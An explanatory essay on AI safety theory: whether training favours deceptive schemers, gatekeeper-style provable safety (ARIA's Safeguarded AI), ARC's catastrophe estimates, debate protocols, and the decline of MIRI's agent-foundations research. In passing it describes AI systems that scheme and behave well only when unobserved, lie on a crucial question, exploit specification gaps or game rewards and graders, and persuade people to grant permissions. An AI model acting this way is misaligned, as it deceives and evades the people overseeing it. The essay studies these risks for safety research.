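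### Which kind of simplicity?

Whether schemers are simpler than honest models depends on how "simple" is defined. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis a nonzero probability favours short descriptions in some code, to within a factor of two. For example, if somebody thinks training has a 70% chance of producing an honest model and a 30% chance of producing a schemer, a code that describes the honest model in one bit and the schemer in two gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/4, both within a factor of two of those probabilities. Somebody with the opposite opinion can swap the two descriptions. The only code that matters for a trained network is one that reflects what training tends to produce, and finding it requires experiments.

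Belrose and Pope think the known tendencies of neural networks count against schemers. Networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower networks, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. They also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. A schemer also needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. These arguments are reasonable for a network that answers immediately, but weaker for one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it acts. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias towards simple functions in 2025, but their functions had nothing resembling a goal, so the result doesn't show whether training favours schemers.

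One experiment with game-playing agents did test which goal training produces. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Running right and collecting the coin had both fitted the training data, and training had favoured the wrong goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless stranger goals would still have fitted the data. This remedy wouldn't work on a schemer that knew it was in training, because it would collect the coin wherever it was.

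Researchers still can't say which features of training make scheming more or less likely. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks which network designs and training methods favour helpful behaviour over deception, and how much depends on a network's random starting weights. It also asks for a replacement for Solomonoff's prior that a computer could use and that would still favour simple hypotheses. With this replacement, the time needed to find the best plan should grow only moderately with the length of the description.

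## What remains of the plan to prove AI systems safe?

Nobody can yet predict which goals training will give a network, but developers could still try to prove that the finished system will do no harm. The proof Yudkowsky described in 2010 would have covered only events inside the processor. Most people who work on safety proofs today also want to cover effects in the outside world, which Goertzel called the harder problem. To do so, they have either stopped trying to prove anything about the AI's goals or settled for something weaker than a proof.

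### What a safety proof needs

A proof that a system won't cause harm has four parts:

- a description of the system, exact enough to work out what it will do
- a model of the world, which gives the consequences of each thing the system might do
- a specification, which defines harm in mathematical terms
- a proof that links them, by showing that if the model is right, the system never causes harm in that sense, or does so with at most some stated probability

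Suppose a neural network sets the heating in a greenhouse once a minute, and harm means a temperature more than 10 degrees from the target. According to the world model, the weather shifts the temperature by at most 0.5 degrees a minute. Someone proves that, from any temperature within the range, the network's setting shrinks the gap to at most nine tenths of its size, before counting the weather. A gap of 10 degrees then becomes at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 = 9.5 degrees, so a temperature that starts within the range stays there. If a storm breaks a pane and the weather can now shift the temperature by 2 degrees a minute, the limit rises to 11. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the guarantee no longer holds because the world model's limit on the weather is now wrong.

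The developers of a large language model have a complete description of it, because they have all the parameters, but that description is hard to use in a proof. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, since each prediction takes a fixed number of steps. Chip designers can prove things about a huge design because they built it from parts with known functions, whereas training doesn't label the parts of a network. Checking every input is also infeasible, because with 50,000 possible symbols there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 symbols.

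The greenhouse is also a simple environment with a simple definition of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice does harm, by contrast, depends on who reads it and what they do next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Enforcing that would take a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which is difficult to develop for a network that nobody understands.

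Testing needs none of these parts, but Dalrymple and colleagues think it can't justify high confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

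### Proofs about outputs

"Guaranteed safe AI" is their name for a family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee can cover the AI's outputs alone, so nobody has to understand the network. One way to do this is to put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world:

1. The AI proposes an action, along with a certificate that the action is safe.
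2. A small, trusted program checks the certificate against the world model and the specification.
3. If the certificate is valid, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a simpler backup system with its own safety proof takes over.

A certificate can be easy to check even if it is very hard to find. In the greenhouse example, the certificate is the claim that the gap never exceeds 10 degrees, which somebody can verify by examining a single minute.

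Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest levels have no model, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include models that human experts have fully audited, and models derived from the laws of physics. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but this may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem. To include people without predicting them, a model can list everything a person might do, and the AI's action must then be safe in every case, though fewer useful actions pass as the list gets longer. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses handle ignorance in much the same way. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists theoretical work by Kosoy in *Funded projects*.

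Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe has at least a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of being safe over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37%.

They also argue that an AI capable of seizing control would need complicated plans that work reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because the AI doesn't need a model that anyone else can audit, and it can change its plan when something goes wrong, while a guarantee has to be right beforehand. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

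### The British programme changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its goals were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In late 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained AI specially for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and would probably soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went towards open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

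Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This undermines the original plan more than any mathematical difficulty does, because a gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get an equally capable AI without one.

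The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure, including systems that contain AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American programme had shown that this could work. Its proven components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Proof suits this task because, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* points out, a defender has to secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one.

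Most of these proofs cover ordinary software, not the AI that helps write it. An operating system with such a proof can stop an AI agent from opening a file without permission, but the agent could still persuade someone to grant permission.

### Estimates that are weaker than proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, does want to analyse the network itself. It looks for "heuristic arguments", which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. Unlike a proof, such an argument can be wrong, and people can improve it by pointing out something it omits.

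ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the idea with a "catastrophe detector", an AI system that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, then train the model to reduce it. Suppose the detector labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring how often this happens by random sampling would take about 10^18 attempts. But if the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, about three million attempts are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10^−18.

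ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 each time. Extrapolating from the sample, as an opinion poll does, would give an average of 1. ARC's method gives about 0.0001, because it has accounted for only a hundred inputs, and the estimate moves to 1 only if there is an explanation of why the others should match. This is a sensible precaution with a model that may behave well only when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

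Some estimates of this kind need no test inputs. Suppose one unit in a network receives a normally distributed number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and outputs the number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, while an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. ARC extends such calculations from layer to layer by tracking means, variances and more complicated correlations.

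ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same time, given an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters. The explanation could be as unreadable to people as the network, since only an algorithm has to use it. In 2025 ARC believed it had such a method for networks with random parameters, and had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Both kinds of network are far simpler than a language model.

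Kolmogorov complexity reappears in this work. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC suggests that the best explanations may be a form of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm can, given a random seed, recreate the game-playing network AlphaZero. But running it means repeating the whole training process. ARC therefore imagines a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC calls these ideas "half-baked" and admits that it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example.

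Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record the structure as training creates it. ARC also needs a definition of good behaviour, which the account calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

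Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

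Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside models, has turned to more immediate goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes judging this research by testing it on today's models with tasks that stand in for important safety problems. One influential example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being evaluated.

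Most interpretability research looks for explanations that people can understand, so this change of direction doesn't show that ARC's unreadable explanations are impossible. But ARC has no complete explanation of a large trained network either, so for now the only complete description a safety proof could use is the network's list of parameters.

### Debate before a weak judge

Computability theory concerns whether a program can solve a problem at all, while complexity theory concerns how much time and memory that takes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to propose AI debate, in which two powerful AI systems argue before a judge who couldn't solve the problem alone.

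Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 5,001, when the true total is 5,000. The judge has time to look up only one number. Alice has to give a total for each half of the list, and the two totals must add up to 5,001. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and her opponent Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After ten rounds, a single number is left, and the judge looks it up and sees that Alice's claim about it is false. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for a broad class of problems, the number of places the judge has to check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

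The method works here because Bob can tell which half is wrong. A dishonest Alice could instead break an easy question into a thousand claims, all extremely hard to check and one of them false. Bob may know that her conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. If he picks a claim at random, he has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments. A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in advance, which gives up much of the method's efficiency.

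Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until the judge can check what is left.

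Bob can now win without finding Alice's mistake. He wins if he gives her claims low probabilities and she can't identify one that is clearly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with about as much computation as she uses. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can find a "stable" way to break up her claim.

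Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a probability of 0.9999, the conclusion has a probability of 90%, but if each has a probability of 0.999, it falls to 37%. Nobody can judge probabilities that precisely, so the argument is unstable. If the conclusion required only that any 600 of the claims be true, it would be almost certain whether each had a probability of 0.90 or 0.89. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it gives up some useful answers for safety.

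The original version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. The corrected theorem still assumes that humans correctly judge the small questions at the end. It also applies to debaters that have found nearly the best strategies, which training may not achieve. The guarantee covers almost all questions from a given source, so a model could satisfy it by answering 9,999 out of 10,000 honestly and lying on the most important one. Debate is therefore a promising way to give accurate rewards in training, but it does not prove that the trained model is safe.

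Other researchers have reduced the number of provers to one for some kinds of problem (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026), but the judge must already have a description of the computation. This excludes tasks that people don't know how to do, which are among those they most want AI for. Developers already use something like debate for mathematics. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), they have trained models at large scale by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

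### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now do much of the proof-writing that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2006. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proof checker Lean verified its proofs. More recently, agents built on Claude wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues' theorems about cooperating programs.

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that the theorem states what people wanted. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple argued in 2025 that proof checkers give AI systems feedback that is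 much harder to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI can still exploit a gap in the specification, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling mannequins.

Specifications are therefore a more obvious bottleneck than proofs. Ammann expects that as checking improves, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The programme is funding work to help them, such as finding surprising cases that a specification allows. AI can also write specifications, but then people have to check that it understood what they wanted and left no loopholes.

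World models are the other bottleneck, at least outside software. A processor follows published rules, so a model of it can be nearly exact, but a model of people or ecosystems has to be learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe to rely on. Small errors can lead to bad decisions, and the system may then learn from the results. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models simple enough in structure for a verifier to analyse, and keep correcting them. So far, the support for this proposal comes from results on separate parts of the problem.

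Cheaper proofs don't guarantee that anyone will use the verified software, either. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will lower the cost of specifications and proofs, but says that very large projects and reluctant organisations may remain obstacles for some time.

### Where critics and defenders disagree

The case against provable safety is strongest for the disasters people fear most, such as an AI manipulating a government or designing a pathogen. These harms depend on human decisions and human biology, which nobody can model exactly. A system proved safe in a model might therefore still cause such harm in the real world, and the proof might lead people to trust it more.

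Defenders can reply that a capable model may pass tests by recognising them. A proof that it can't escape a particular computer system doesn't depend on its honesty, its goals or whether it can detect that it is being watched. This supports using proofs to restrict what an AI can do, and the new British projects include work of this kind. Such proofs don't help much with an AI whose job is to advise people, because its advice has to leave the system.

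Christiano's argument for ARC in that case is that the alternatives may fail too. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If he is right, a research plan with a 10% chance of success is worth pursuing, but nobody should count on it.

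## Why did most researchers turn away from these theories?

Few people worked on the theories that grew out of AIXI and the Löbian obstacle. From 2013 the main organization developing them was MIRI, which spent about $2 million in 2016. As AI safety became a profession, most newcomers chose to study trained neural networks, and in 2024 MIRI parted ways with its own team of theorists. The success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, seems to be only part of the cause, because some of the strongest objections to the theories came before it.

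### Objections from before the boom

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked at the Singularity Institute several times on behalf of donors. GiveWell (2010) agreed in a June blog post that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) set out the reasons. He imagined that the institute had built an extremely powerful AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goal was Friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a bad prior that caused no trouble until it had already changed the world. He quoted Dai's point that cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of proving systems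 secure. Karnofsky worried most that nobody could test the theory by experiment before switching the AI on.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very capable AI could likewise be a "tool" that reports which action scores highest, and why, without carrying it out. Finally, he gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. The makers of the voice assistant Siri could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was, so friendliness might come as part of getting an AI to work at all.

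That was a good guess about chatbots, which companies train to be helpful because nobody would use them otherwise. The guess about tools was less accurate, since developers soon turned language models into agents that write and run code. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, accepted that most of Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

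None of this depended on neural networks. Karnofsky's essay appeared a few months before a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the deep learning boom. MIRI made mathematical theory its main work in 2013, after that win.

### The conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky arranged a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013 because he kept hearing criticism of MIRI's strategy from two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), shows that MIRI did not expect others to build AI from theorems. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared a safe AI to autopilot software, which needs a different architecture because its designers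 want guarantees about its behavior.

Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system, of the kind Google might train within 10 or 20 years, that worked well although nobody understood its internals. Yudkowsky was mostly happy with that, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the part supplied only beliefs. He was much more nervous about learned parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code. He also thought that a safe architecture could include many kinds of parts, but that nobody could add safety to a big system that someone else had already built.

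Today's AI agents are close to the case that worried him, because the same learned parameters store a model's knowledge and determine its actions.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the start. He argued that the more technical work is done on safety, the later builders can add it. AI companies have since added it later, training models for safety after pretraining. He also thought that robust systems, such as the brain, have no small central part whose failure would ruin the whole system. He therefore expected that a method of choosing actions that had worked 10,000 times would not suddenly choose a terrible one.

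Yudkowsky answered that the 10,000 successes are good evidence only about actions taken in similar circumstances. If somebody draws 1,000 good balls from a well-mixed barrel, the next ball has less than about a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. But a superintelligent AI would be in circumstances that no earlier test had included, so its next action would be like a ball from a different barrel.

He also said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AI project that was unconcerned about safety and about to destroy the world. MIRI's theory could therefore help only builders who designed for safety from the beginning. Companies that train networks don't design the internal workings of their systems, so the theory had no users.

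### A rival agenda

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described how a learning system such as a cleaning robot might cause accidents by breaking things on the way to its goal, gaming its reward, or failing in unfamiliar surroundings. The paper suggested experiments on each problem, so a student with a small network could now work on a version of the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky.

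Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano, Christopher Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote the paper. MIRI (2016) noted that the first four were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. The same four reviewed MIRI's papers that year.

MIRI's agenda at the time was Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its longest part, "highly reliable agent designs", covered world models for embedded agents, decision theory, probabilities for unproven mathematics, and trust in successors. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff. The review then went as follows:

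- Two of the four advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed these four results.
- MIRI was keeping the fifth result, logical induction, confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.
- Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter for safety.
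- The advisers and staff discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The one clear exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem prover that reasons about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

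Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant despite its doubts, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention to it.

The review had weaknesses: it left out older work, no outsider saw the strongest result, and the advisers had just helped write a competing agenda. But Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest and was the most favourable of the four, still didn't persuade the others. Soares, MIRI's director, called the reviews very valuable in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed, and it replied that two of the papers they thought unimportant had led directly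 to logical induction.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published his assessment of highly reliable agent designs. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he could not find any case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped someone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker kind of usefulness.

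Dewey gave about a 20% chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little else to rely on. He lowered this to 10% because he thought another approach would probably make the theory unnecessary. That approach, which followed Christiano, was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. An AI with only a rough idea of what people want would know that they don't want it to kill them, and would ask when it was unsure.

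He also took the theory's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it. His own example makes that evidence look weak. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for how few professional philosophers had taken it up.

Soares replied that small early decisions can cause problems for decades. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and attackers still exploit the resulting bugs. Soares thought AIXI had had little influence partly because AI researchers already used its components. Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

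Dewey was right about which approach would suit the AI that people later built. It is less clear whether that approach is safe, since models trained on human approval and automatic graders have also learned to exploit both.

### A defence of impossible computers

*Unbounded analysis* explains most fully why MIRI studied agents that no computer could run. It develops the comparison with chess that Yudkowsky also used to defend the work on tiling agents. In an 1836 essay about a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He didn't see how gears could choose a move, since no chess move follows necessarily from the one before, as each step does in arithmetic.

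In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas to get to Deep Blue's victory. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a chess machine had to do. *MIRI's Approach* applies the same reasoning to AI safety, arguing that anyone who can't say how to build a safe AI with unlimited computing power is "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work" involved. According to the paper, MIRI therefore looked for problems it could not solve even in a much easier version of the task, with plenty of computing power and very simple goals.

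AIXI was the model for this method. In *AIXI*, Yudkowsky and Muhia call it the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents, after the idealised objects in physics problems.

The method's defenders knew some of its dangers. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are easier to miss. A theorist can also assume the difficulty away, for example by letting an agent simulate its successor perfectly. The agent can then easily decide whether to trust the successor, but it has to be bigger than the successor. Or the theorist can name the difficulty and leave it in the formula, as in "AIXI's expected reward, plus the value of any effects on the agent's own hardware", where nobody can calculate the second term. *Unbounded analysis* treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign.

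The argument works for problems that people solve by writing down a method, but machine learning made it possible to solve problems without writing one down. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a cat, but a network trained on labelled pictures can recognise one. MIRI could fairly answer that this offers little reassurance about safety, because people can check whether a network identifies cats correctly but not how it will behave once it is more powerful than they are.

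The comparison with Shannon also supports work on tiling agents less than it seems to. Shannon went on, in the same paper, to describe a practical chess program that looks a few moves ahead and counts the pieces, whereas work on tiling agents remained entirely theoretical for about nine years. The Darwin Gödel Machine eventually did rewrite itself usefully, but it succeeded because it dropped the requirement to prove that each change would be an improvement.

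Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, call the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field. Some supporters hoped to build an AI directly from a precise theory. Others wanted only to become less confused, so that they could help whoever built AI by another method. The shift to neural networks ruined the first plan, but the second was still possible.

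### MIRI changes course

MIRI got more money for its research after the critical review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. A highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively, although most of the advisers' arguments were still unfavorable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, made in February 2019. By then MIRI's main effort had moved elsewhere.

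| Years | MIRI's main work | Why it moved on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2012 | Building communities around reasoning and existential risk | Other groups had taken over much of this work |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, with a machine learning agenda added in May 2016 | It put more effort into a new, engineering-heavy programme |
| 2017–2020 | The engineering-heavy programme, private by default | Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it |
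| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan | It found no technical plan it believed in |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication | Still its main work |

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering programme had "largely failed". A MIRI employee later said the programme had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought the agent foundations team had been a clear success, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

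MIRI announced its turn to policy in January 2024. It no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and it had found politicians and the public more willing to listen after the release of ChatGPT. In a poll the previous autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. One leader dissented in the announcement, arguing that in the longer term MIRI had the most to offer through research.

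The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. One reader thought it was odd that MIRI wanted governments to stop AI development so that people had time to solve alignment, but wouldn't support the people trying to solve it. An employee answered that the leaders didn't have enough hope in this particular research, though the employee was glad it existed.

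MIRI's warnings changed less than its research. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the book reached the same conclusions about trained networks as Yudkowsky had once reached about the hand-written programs he imagined. A MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. In this view, a powerful AI is hard to make safe even if people understand every part of it, and trained networks are even harder because people don't understand them fully.

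### Where the people went

Several people who had worked on the theory of AIXI became deep learning researchers or their close colleagues. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before the boom, and Hutter, Laurent Orseau and Tom Everitt later joined the company. So did Joel Veness, who had led the work on the AIXI approximation that played Pacman. He co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 paper on a network that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen's pixels.

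Jan Leike, who had shown with Hutter how badly AIXI can go wrong with a bad prior, was at DeepMind by early 2017. A Future of Life Institute newsletter lists him as MIRI's new research adviser. He later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on assigning probabilities to one's own probabilities, went to OpenAI and then founded ARC.

Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with two other researchers. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in which a simulated robot or game player did better. One network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second network. In outline, this method is close to what Hibbard had proposed in 2004. Developers later used it to train chatbots.

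The paper needed none of the mathematics of AIXI, but it still addressed the question discussed on the mailing lists of how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down.

### How well the explanations fit the dates

One explanation is that the theories didn't address trained networks. This fits the advisers' verdict in 2016 and Dewey's in 2017, but it doesn't explain Karnofsky's objections in 2012. MIRI's more practical programme may also count against it, since that programme did no better, but too little of it is public for outsiders to tell how much it involved networks.

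The theories' own failures only partly explain why researchers turned away. AIXI partly failed by its own standards, since Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that its claims to optimality depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. Agent foundations also fell short of its larger aim, since nobody combined its separate results into a full description of a reliable agent. But failure doesn't fit the timing, because the programme's most admired result, logical induction, appeared in 2016, just a year before MIRI shifted its main effort to engineering.

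Shorter timelines explain the events of 2023 and 2024 well. MIRI's leaders said they no longer expected technical work to succeed in time, and slow research with no obvious application is one of the first things people drop when they believe that. In 2016, however, the advisers had objected to more than the speed of the work. They generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk.

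Funding explains less of MIRI's own turn away from these theories than one might expect. Open Philanthropy's general support grants of 2016, 2017 and 2019 came to $6.9 million, and another of about $7.7 million followed in 2020. Support in 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraising campaign, so it could have afforded to keep its theorists. Funders probably had more influence on everyone else. Dewey thought that money for AI safety should mainly increase the number of knowledgeable researchers, and that agent foundations was worse at this because it had so few supporters among AI researchers. Getting less money for that reason would make it harder for the field to gain supporters.

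Of the possible explanations, the attraction of quick experiments fits the widest range of dates. Legg inferred in 2006 that work on very general predictors would have to become experimental, and Karnofsky was asking for feedback in 2012. In those years there was little to experiment on, so people who worried about superhuman AI either did theory or did nothing technical. After 2016 they could train a network, watch it game its reward, change something and try again within weeks. This would have drawn people away even from a theory that was doing well. The record doesn't show how much it mattered compared with other attractions of the AI companies, such as good salaries and large computers.

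### Who still does this work

Agent foundations survives in 2026 as a small, scattered field. After the team left MIRI, supporters set up an organisation, AFFINE, to raise money for several of the team's former members, but it received only relatively small grants, and most of them have had to apply for funding individually. MIRI's budget for 2026 is about $8 million, four times what it spent in 2016. Most of it goes to communication, policy research and running costs, though MIRI still supports a little technical work on alignment.

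Other researchers work elsewhere. Kosoy, whose work has received British government funding through ARIA, published a paper on predicting sequences in April 2026, which is listed on LessWrong under *Agent foundations*. The research group Dovetail seeks a mathematical understanding of AI agents, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*. In autumn 2025, Cole Wyeth launched a website and reading groups for people who study AIXI. Hutter and Legg still write about the theory at Google DeepMind, as in *From AGI to ASI*.

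Not everyone in the field recommends it to others. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down, and that its author does theory only because that is where their talents lie.

In August 2025, Alex Altair of Dovetail tried to explain the field to sceptics in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025). Altair wrote that it was neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it uses mathematics to study powerful agents, a real phenomenon that doesn't exist yet. Altair found it hard to imagine how experiments would be relevant, and compared the work to Turing's, which came before electronic computers.

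An anonymous critic replied to the post that humans and language models are already somewhat intelligent and somewhat agent-like, so a theory of agency should explain something about them. The critic argued that if it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. The critic also warned against taking computability theory as a model. Computation turned out to have a simple and exact definition, but many other things that people understand intuitively don't, and agency might be one of those.

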